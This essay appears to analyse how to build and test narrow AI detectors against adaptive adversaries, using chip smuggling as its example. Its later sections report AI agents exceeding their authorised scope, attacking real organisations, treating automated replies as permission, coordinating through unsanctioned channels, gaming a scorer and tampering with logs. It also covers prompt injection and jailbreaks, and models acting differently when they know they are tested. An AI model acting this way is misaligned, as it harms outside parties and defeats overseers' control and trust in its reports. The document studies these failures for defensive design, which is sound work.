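A detector can start missing more violations even when smugglers haven't adapted. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes four ways conditions can move away from a system's training data. For a chip detector, universities might start buying chips, which makes the orders unfamiliar. Smuggling might become more common because prices in China have risen. The government might change the law, so that a sale the detector learned to treat as legal is now a violation. Or smugglers might change their orders to fool the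 detector. The agency can often deal with a change in the law or in the amount of smuggling by editing a table or moving a threshold, and it would be a mistake to buy a more capable model for that.

### Anticipating the adversary's next change

An update will last longer if it allows for the adversary's response. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out how a spam filter could do this. They treated filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, for example because extra words make the advertisement less persuasive. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and may also have to spend resources to get each piece of information about a message.

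The spammer disguises a message only if

gain from getting it through > cost of the cheapest disguise that works

In an invented example, a mailing list for linguists receives 212 messages that contain the word "cheap", and some of them also contain "linguistics".

| Words in the message | Honest messages | Spam before disguise | Spam after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" only | 1 | 200 | 0 |
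| "Cheap" and "linguistics" | 10 | 1 | 201 |

The filter's owner gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message delivered, and loses 10 for each honest message blocked. Before spammers disguise their messages, the filter should block those that contain "cheap" but not "linguistics" and deliver those that contain both. But a spammer who gains 20 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each added word will add "linguistics" to all 200 blocked messages, and an ordinary filter will then deliver them.

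The filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed runs the spammer's calculation in advance. For each incoming message, it computes which spam messages a spammer would have disguised to look like this one and adds them to the spam that would look like this anyway. In the example, this gives an expected 201 spam messages and 10 honest ones containing both words. Blocking them scores 201 − 100 = 101 and delivering them scores 10 − 201 = −191, so the filter blocks them.

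Different penalties can reverse the filter's decision. If the spammer lost 25 points for an extra word, the spammer would not disguise any spam, and the filter should deliver the messages with both words. If the owner lost 100 points for blocking an honest message, blocking would score 201 − 1,000 = −799, and the filter would do better to let the disguised spam through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a real linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking an honest message, an ordinary filter caught 387 of the spam messages. A simulated spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message then got all 481 past it. The filter that anticipated these additions caught 388 spam messages and blocked no honest ones, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two honest messages even before the spammer changed anything. This is possible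 because, when the spammer disguises every message, any message that still looks like undisguised spam comes from an honest sender.

When the simulated spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter caught 73 messages and the anticipating filter caught 317. Anticipation helped less here but still recovered most of the loss.

The filter needs an adversary model, as premise 3 says, but only a very small one. The model lists the changes a spammer can make, what each change costs, and what a delivered message is worth. It couldn't predict anything else about spammers. This is more evidence against premise 4, that the ability to model people carries over from one threat to another.

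Even this small model can be wrong, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. If the spammer in the example hasn't discovered that "linguistics" helps, the filter will block ten honest messages to stop one spam message. A bank that overestimates how much launderers know about its detector could similarly end up suspecting customers because they look innocent.

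The simulated spammer could also make only a fixed set of changes. A real spammer could put the advertisement in a picture instead, and the filter can't calculate the cost of a change that nobody has described to it. Dalvi and colleagues expected such systems to always need regular human intervention, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

The two sides also kept responding to each other. In the version where the spammer could only add words, the contest never settled, and the filter's score alternated between two values. Innocent words became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them until they looked innocent again, then went back to using them. The filter kept changing but did not become any broader. An endless arms race therefore need not produce an increasingly general detector, at least while the moves stay within a fixed list.

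### Spam, malware and payment fraud

Spam filters of this kind worked well at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and people had to rebuild the filters by hand each time the tactics changed. Researchers were slow to study these changes. Fawcett (2004) complained in *“In vivo” spam filtering* that they generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem.

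Experiments by Dalvi and colleagues suggest that a deliberate opponent does much more damage than ordinary change. They trained their filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection, in which the honest messages were about conferences and jobs. The filters did only marginally worse than those trained on that second collection. One round of deliberate evasion reduced the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero.

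An operator can't use that fall to predict how quickly a detector will decay in service, because the simulated spammer knew everything and adapted immediately. To measure the decay, an operator could keep last year's version running alongside the current one, without acting on its output, and compare how many newly confirmed cases each catches. If the old version still catches nearly as many, the updates are doing little to keep up with adversaries. The comparison leaves out violations that nobody has discovered, so it will probably make both versions look better than they are.

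Developers of malware detectors have tried to prepare for evasion by simulating it. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik explained a method called iterative retraining. Engineers train a detector, generate disguised examples that fool it, add these to the training data, and train it again. They repeat this until the detector meets some standard.

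The examples have to resemble what a real attacker could do. Vorobeychik distinguished between changing the numbers that a detector calculates from a file and changing the file itself so that it still does harm. Changing the numbers is much easier, but some of the results may not match any file that someone could make. A chip detector could similarly be trained on imaginary front companies that use less electricity than their own lights need. The agency's engineers would have to know something about real companies to avoid this, but that knowledge wouldn't have to be built into the detector.

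Preparing for evasion can also make a detector worse at its ordinary work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Engineers often make a system harder to fool by preventing it from using patterns that an attacker could manipulate, but some of those patterns are useful. Suppose many new front companies list the same telephone number. A smuggler can easily change the number, so a robust detector should ignore it, but it will then miss the smugglers who don't bother. CSET recommends using several different systems, including some without machine learning. For example, the agency could keep a simple rule that flags shared telephone numbers alongside a model that ignores them.

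Payment fraud has changed in much the same way as cash structuring. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of game, describes fraudsters who replace one huge transaction with many smaller ones. A bank can again respond by adding up the smaller transactions.

These contests show that narrow detectors can last a long time if people maintain them. They are weaker evidence about what operators will do now, because spam filters in 2004 and malware detectors in 2019 had no cheap general-purpose model to replace them. The DNA industry offers a more recent comparison. AI assistance made customer checks much cheaper, which is a good reason to use a language model even if no customer ever adapts. The response to AI-disguised proteins was a patch that improved the existing narrow screening tools. In these two cases, the pressure to adopt a general-purpose model came from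 price rather than evasion.

Operators should record which of these reasons led them to change models. If they switched because of price, a cheaper narrow model could lead them to switch back. If they switched because the general-purpose model caught new evasions that the narrow one missed, that would support the argument that adversaries force detectors to become general.

### Whether competition produces general ability

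Competing with an adversary may make a system more general even if nobody intends it to. A well-known early test is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, in which simulated agents played in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but neither earned rewards for using the objects.

At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could start. Later, the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it to a shelter, so the hiders learned to lock the boxes in place. Each side's success gave the other a new problem, and no one had planned the sequence.

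OpenAI then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks. It compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents whose earlier training had rewarded exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tests, but neither their performance nor their speed of learning improved drastically. They could place objects precisely when building a shelter in the game, but a small amount of further training wasn't enough for them to use this skill in other settings.

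Later work has found more transfer, but in language models already general before the training. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play text games against copies of themselves, and reported that their reasoning improved. Training against a fixed opponent failed, but self-play kept producing improvement because the opponent also got stronger. However, *Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play can teach knowledge that is useful only in one game, such as that a king beats a queen. It proposes rewarding games in which the model's reasoning looks transferable, which suggests that rewarding wins alone does not reliably produce general ability.

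*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the effect of competition from other causes. The researchers had a language model write 26 new two-player games and added them to three existing ones: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. A large model played these games against itself, and four smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Then each smaller model played against a copy of itself. The researchers tested the models on 13 sets of non-game questions about mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

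Most of the four models' improvement came from imitating the large model's reasoning, which raised their average scores by between 4.8 and 17 percentage points. Playing against themselves added only another 0.3 to 2.8 points. With an older method of estimating how good each move was, two of the four became slightly worse during self-play. For one of the models, ordinary reasoning problems were considerably better training than the games.

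Training on a wider variety of games also raised one model's average score, from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, when the number of recorded games was held constant. These scores come from imitation training, so they don't measure competition directly. A chip detector faces only one kind of opponent, which is something like training on one family of games, and the evidence suggests that this is a poor way to acquire general ability. An agency that trained the same model against smugglers, tax cheats and spies would have more reason to expect its skills to carry over.

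Most detectors learn from records of what adversaries have already done rather than by playing against themselves, so they have fewer opportunities to practise planning. If engineers train a detector alongside an AI system that invents smuggling schemes, they should examine both. The system that invents the schemes is the one learning to plan, and the engineers can leave it in the laboratory.

### Who does the adapting

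Kriuk defines a system as narrow in a particular setting if people have to change it whenever conditions require different behaviour, regardless of the range of things it can do. It becomes less narrow as it makes more of these changes itself. Kriuk therefore regards most large general-purpose models as narrow, because people still write their instructions, choose their data and train them further for new uses.

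By this definition, the agency's detector stays narrow even if the agency replaces a small model with a general-purpose one, as long as staff still decide every change. A tiny spam filter that revised itself whenever spammers changed tactics would be less narrow, even though it could only sort mail. Most supporters of narrow guardians mean almost the opposite by "narrow". Someone who steals the general-purpose model gets all of its abilities, no matter who was responsible for updating it.

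Kriuk's definition is more useful as a supplement to task scope and capability scope than as a replacement for them, because it identifies a difference that neither covers. Suppose two agencies use identical detectors on the same day, but one agency's staff approve each update while the other's detector revises itself. A month later, the first agency still has the detector it tested, while the second may have an untested one with a different error rate and perhaps different criteria for what counts as suspicious.

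The second agency may also be unable to explain a past decision. Kriuk points out that when a system's settings change during operation, the settings behind a result depend on when it was produced. If a company sues over a shipment held in March, the agency needs the March version of the detector and a record of the changes that led to it.

To measure how far a system does its own adapting, Kriuk suggests an index:

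(1 − settings people must choose / settings for a hand-tuned system) × relative performance

If a detector needs 10 human choices for each new threat, compared with 50 for a hand-tuned one, and performs 90% as well, its index score is (1 − 10/50) × 0.9 = 0.72. Kriuk calls the index crude. For a guardian AI, which choices people give up matters much more than how many. Letting the detector choose how fast it learns is a technical convenience, but letting it choose which records to read gives it authority over people's privacy. A second version of the index gives important settings more weight, but someone still has to decide which settings are important.

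It can also be unclear where the system ends. Many companies use a program to retrain a model automatically every night. The system changes itself if it includes that program, but not if it is only the model. Kriuk would generally still call this setup narrow, because people designed the retraining procedure and the system doesn't choose a new one when conditions change. But under either definition, the practical risk is the same if nobody checks the new model before it starts holding shipments. A mandate should therefore list what may change without a person's approval rather than rely on the word "self-adapting".

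### What it costs to wait for people

The obvious advantage of a self-revising detector is speed. Suppose a detector catches 80% of shipments that use familiar methods and 20% of those that use a new one, and that smugglers switch methods every 90 days. If people take 30 days to update the detector, it catches 60% of shipments on average. If it updates itself in two days, it catches about 79%. The difference grows when smugglers switch more often. If they switch every 30 days, the detector updated by people is always out of date and catches 20%, while the self-revising one catches 76%.

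But retraining may be only a small part of the delay. Suppose investigators take 20 of the 30 days to notice the new method and six to confirm which shipments used it, and engineers spend the last four on retraining and approval. If the detector could instantly retrain itself and approve the update, its average would rise from 60% to about 63%. Halving the time investigators take to notice the method would instead raise the average to 67%, and people would stay in charge of every update.

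Spam is unusual because recipients can report a bad message within minutes. Automatic retraining can remove much of the delay in updating a filter, and a mistake usually does little harm. With smuggled chips, confirmation may take months, and a detector that retrains before then has to learn from its own guesses. If it has wrongly accepted a front company's orders, it may treat them as examples of honest business and accept the next such company more readily.

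Adversaries can exploit the update process. At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology described how his team had fooled a system for detecting computer worms by feeding it misleading traffic that corrupted its training data. People who review new training cases can also be fooled, but they can compare the cases with evidence from outside the detector and reject an update that looks wrong.

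David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggested at the same workshop that a machine should decide when confidence in it is high and the consequences are small, and that a person should decide when confidence is low and the consequences are large. An agency could apply the same principle to updates by letting its detector adjust the order in which inspectors see cases but requiring human approval before it stops flagging a type of company. In an emergency, an official could write a temporary rule in an afternoon while engineers retrained the model.

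For a company that screens DNA orders, even a very fast update may come too late, because a single missed order could be catastrophic. Such a company would gain more from looking in advance for new ways to disguise dangerous orders than from letting the detector update itself overnight.

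## Keeping a broad model in a narrow role, and testing that it stays there

A customs agency that switches its chip detector to a general-purpose model may still be able to keep the detector's role narrow by controlling what the model reads, which answers it can give, and who acts on them.

### Translation and detection

Drexler argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do only one job. His example is machine translation. To translate any text as well as a skilled person, a system would need to know about human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. Developers therefore train translation systems on very broad collections of text and have good reason to keep adding knowledge. The system still only takes in text and returns a translation. Learning more chemistry improves its translations of chemistry textbooks but does not lead it to run experiments.

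One of Google's systems learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages with no more parameters than a system for a single pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair systems. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages. The system had apparently learned something about meaning as well as vocabulary, though its task was still translation. The training examples and scoring method made that task clear enough that nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

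Drexler expects many other tasks to work in the same way, from driving a car to planning a city's transport, but he calls the range of such tasks "an open question". He also warns that a similar understanding of people could create enormous risks if an autonomous corporation used it to maximise profit without constraint. In his view, the risk depends mainly on what a system uses its knowledge for.

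Drexler returned to the argument in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when developers could easily redirect one model's broad knowledge from task to task. He thought further training, and instructions for specific short tasks, helped keep such models focused, and he described the result as "flawed, but bounded". He also warned that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst of them. This is a weaker claim than the one he made for the older translation systems, which had learned only to translate. A language model remains a translator only as long as it follows its instructions.

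A translator also normally has no opponent. Someone writing a German contract doesn't try to make the English translation come out wrong, but a front company words its ownership statement to get a particular answer from the detector. If the detector is a language model, the company can also try to change its task, perhaps by adding an instruction to approve the order. Language models receive instructions and data both as text, so they sometimes follow instructions contained in the data.

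Developers train models to resist manipulation, but this training is unreliable. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal one works on many different requests.

A detector's output is easier to restrict than a translator's, because it needs to return only "flag" or "clear", while a translator can return any text. A smuggler who completely fools the detector gets one wrong answer about one order. But a detector would often do better with one more record, so its owner will always have a reason to let it read more, whereas a translator usually has nearly everything it needs on the page.

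### Limits around the model

Suppose the agency uses the model to judge whether a company's account of its owners makes sense. It can give the model a fixed file for each case, containing the order, the ownership papers, an extract from the company register and the site's electricity use. The model can't search the web or open another company's file. This protects the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the order, and an adversary can influence the model only through documents the agency has chosen to include. But the model will miss any case where the decisive evidence is outside the file.

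A restricted file may also reveal more than its designer intended. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which it placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed-off environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A chip order could similarly contain the inspector's name in an email header, so someone should check sample files for such clues before the detector goes into service.

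A small program can restrict the model's output by accepting only "flag" or "clear" and sending the case to a person if the model returns anything else. Investigators will also want a reason, because a flag alone doesn't tell them where to look. However, a written explanation can be misleading, and it can pass a smuggler's words on to whoever reads it next, including another AI system.

Explanations create a further problem if engineers train the detector on investigators' reactions. Drexler points out that an adviser optimised to produce results in the world is also optimised to get its advice accepted, which favours manipulation. A detector rewarded whenever an investigator agrees with it may learn to write convincing explanations for weak cases. Engineers can instead reward it for confirmed violations. They can also have it choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "address differs from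 the register", and give a page number for investigators to check.

The agency can start a fresh copy of the model for each case and delete it afterwards. Drexler recommends using fixed systems without memory, each with only the information relevant to its own problem, mainly to stop several AI systems from colluding to deceive people. For the customs agency, this also keeps a smuggler from using five harmless orders to make the model less likely to flag the sixth. However, the model can't detect one purchase divided among five companies if it has only one company's file. A simple program can keep running totals and add them to the file, so that the model has the combined number of chips without the other companies' papers.

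The agency can also leave all action to its staff, so the detector cannot hold a shipment or write to a customer.

Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits, so they are much more reliable than an instruction. But they don't reduce the detector's capability scope, so a thief who copies the model without the agency's software can use it without these limits.

### Ten thousand alerts

The limits also leave a lot of work for the people who receive the alerts. Suppose customers place a million orders a year, one of them is a violation, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alerts a year. If it catches 90% of violations, about one alert in 11,000 will be genuine.

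At 30 minutes per alert, the agency needs 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time investigators. Each of them will see a genuine case roughly once every three years. An investigator who closed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99.99% of the time, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would see an excellent record. The manager could catch this by secretly adding invented violations to the queue, but the investigators would still spend nearly all their time on honest companies.

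Reducing the number of alerts is difficult. To get down to 100 a year, the agency needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A second test could in principle remove 99% of the false alerts, but it would need different evidence from the first. An honest company that looks suspicious because it is new will look suspicious on any test that takes its age into account. The second test will also miss some violations. If each test catches 90% of the violations that reach it, the two in sequence catch 81%.

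The agency will therefore be tempted to have AI investigate the alerts. At the costs that IFP reports for checking DNA customers, 10,000 checks would cost about $140,000 by hand and $12,000 with AI assistance. But investigation is broader work than detection, so the agency would be putting a general system behind its narrow detector. An investigator looks up a company's directors, telephones its landlord, asks why it wants 10,000 chips before its building has electricity, and uses the answer to decide what to look up next. An AI system that did all this would need access to the web and to records about people who have never bought a chip, and it would have to talk with the adversary.

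After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, their developer, Anthropic, searched its records in 2026 for other incidents. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. People would have needed about 96 working years to read them at one minute each, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

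Claude had the narrow role in this review of reading transcripts and reporting what it found. It found the four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is far too few to show how many unknown incidents the review would have missed. Anthropic was also relying on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, which might share a blind spot with the reviewer.

A customs agency could copy the arrangement. A script would collect the same six documents about every flagged company, and the model would read them and return a score. Investigators could then spend ten hours on each of the 500 highest-scoring companies instead of half an hour on each of 10,000. They would miss the genuine case if the model ranked it below the top 500, but the model would never have to decide what to look for next or speak to anyone.

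### When the model chooses its own steps

If the agency wants AI to follow up leads, it needs an agent, a system in which a model takes an action, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it reaches a goal. A classifier that returns a flag has two possible outputs, and its designer can think through the consequences of both. An agent with the task "find out whether this company has a data centre" could check a register, email the landlord or break into the landlord's computer. Its task is narrow, but nobody has listed the steps it may take, so the agency has to deal with an open-ended range of actions from its own system as well as from its adversaries.

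Several results from 2026 show capable agents taking steps outside their assigned tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran on OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. In a simulated security test with a limited scope, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block this activity in Astra, and the attacks could not reach any live system.

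After AISI clarified in the instructions that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It also often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If an agency lets its agent ask for more authority, the system should therefore refuse automatically unless a person approves the request.

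Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's test but better in OpenAI's own tests. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and reports about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's results may both be right for the conditions they tested, but a customs agency could not apply either set of rates to an agent that reads company registers.

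Like Astra, other models sometimes exceed their scope. In July 2026 AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted a model as cheating if it pursued the goal by doing something that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task's scope. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

Some agents have also acted against real targets. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, with live internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. None of the actions succeeded. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't say how the agents were allowed to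 use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

The software developer Simon Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. The agents used access that AISI had given them for one purpose to do something else, without having to escape from anything. An investigating agent with a password to the whole company register could do the same, even if its instructions limit which companies it should look up.

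In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

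Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarizes the main findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

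Nobody had assigned these agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident also shows a weakness in the plan to use a fresh copy of the model for each case. The sandboxes were separate, but a shared message board let the agents pass on what they had learned. An agency that wants a detector without memory has to check every place where one copy can write and another can read, including the notes field in a case file.

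All of these agents were doing offensive security work, often without the safeguards that come with released models. An agent that checks ownership documents will have fewer occasions to break into anything, and may do so far less often. But these cases show that a narrow assignment does not guarantee that a capable agent will stay within narrow limits.

Newer models are also better at getting past technical barriers. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models a single narrow objective, and the models designed experiments, built their own tools and drew on several fields of computing to reach it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no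 human security team was defending the network.

A misconfigured router also gave the models in that test a better starting position than AISI intended. In Anthropic's tests, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. A finished system can lack a limit that its specification calls for, so someone has to try to break each limit.

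An agency can have many follow-up enquiries made without giving the model free access. The model could choose from a list of six requests, such as "obtain the site's electricity bills" or "confirm the lease with the landlord", and an ordinary program or a clerk would carry out the request. The designer can work out the worst use of each request before the system goes into service. The list won't cover every lead, so a person handles the rest.

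### A test in four parts

The agency needs evidence about both the role and the model inside it. It could require the following test before a detector goes into service and after each retraining:

1. Accuracy on the mandate. Once engineers have frozen the detector, people who know the smuggling trade invent front companies that use methods absent from its training data. The detector judges these along with a large sample of honest companies.

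2. Performance outside the mandate. Testers remove the software around the model, as a thief would, and give the model other tasks. These might include writing a program, finding tax fraud and planning a smuggling route.

3. The cost of restoring outside abilities. Testers train a copy of the model on the outside tasks and record how much they spend before it reaches a set score.

4. Actions beyond authority. Testers put the whole system, with its real tools, in a simulated agency where breaking a rule would help it to finish a case. They count the runs in which it reads or does anything the mandate doesn't allow.

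Suppose the agency tests three designs. The first is a small model trained only on past cases. The second is a trimmed model, meaning a general-purpose model from which engineers have tried to remove unrelated skills. Both return only a flag. The third is an unaltered general-purpose model that works as an agent and investigates cases itself. All figures in this table are invented.

| Invented result | Small model | Trimmed model | General-purpose agent |
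|---|---|---|---|
| New front companies caught, out of 50 | 22 | 36 | 42 |
| Honest companies flagged, out of 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Outside tasks passed, out of 200 | 4 | 20 | 170 |
| Cost of training the model to pass 150 outside tasks | Over $50,000 (testers stopped) | $600 | Nothing |
| Runs with an action beyond authority, out of 300 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The trimmed model appears narrow until the testers retrain it, which restores its unrelated skills. Those skills still belong to its capability scope because the retraining costs $600, far less than building a new system. The agent is the most accurate detector, but in 3% of runs it did something it had no permission to do. At that rate, it would do so in about 300 cases a year if it investigated 10,000 alerts.

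### What the test can miss

The trimmed model caught 72% of the 50 front companies, but with a sample that small, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. The sample of honest companies has to be much larger because false alarms are rare. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about one company in a sample of 100 honest ones, which is too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

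A larger sample would not help with evasions the testers failed to imagine. They can reduce this problem by bringing in people from outside the agency and letting them try again after each failure, with the same feedback a real smuggler would get. Even so, the result only measures how well the detector does against these people, who have less to gain than a smuggler with $100 million of chips to sell.

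Tests of outside abilities cover only the tasks the testers chose, and a model may fail a task because the testers gave it too little help. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured capability, so a test with a low limit can make a model look narrower than it is. Still, the agency would learn more from a limited test than Michaud and colleagues learned about their pruned digit and language models.

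The agency should report the score for tax fraud separately from the score for programming. If a detector trained only on chip smuggling could also catch tax cheats, that would be direct evidence for premise 4, that the ability to model people carries over from one threat to another. A general-purpose model's success would be weaker evidence, because its original training may have included material about tax fraud.

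The $600 that the testers spent restoring the trimmed model's abilities is only an upper limit on the cost, because someone with better data or a better method might do it for $60. A model can also do well on the test of outside tasks but badly on the retraining test. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training.

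The agency also has to compare the restored abilities with what a thief could get elsewhere. If anyone can download a general model that writes equally good software, a thief gains little by restoring the detector's programming skills. The detector's knowledge of how investigators choose cases may be much more valuable, so the tests of outside abilities should include tasks that depend on it, such as writing a cover story that the agency's own staff would believe.

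A test in which a system never exceeds its authority is weak evidence unless it includes a very large number of runs. After 300 such runs, the true rate of exceeding authority could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 cases among 10,000 alerts. The testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one in 10,000. For the small and trimmed models, the software that accepts only two answers is better evidence, and the testers should spend their time attacking it.

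An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September results. AISI found information from earlier incidents useful for designing tests, but considers finding new kinds of failure an urgent open problem. OpenAI similarly cautions in its Astra documentation that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

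The agency should set the pass marks before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse the most accurate system. If it has decided to reject any system that exceeds its authority in more than one run in 1,000, the general-purpose agent fails, even though it caught the most front companies. The agency can take away the agent's tools and test it again, but it has to repeat the accuracy test too, since some of the 42 catches may have depended on records the agent had no permission to read.
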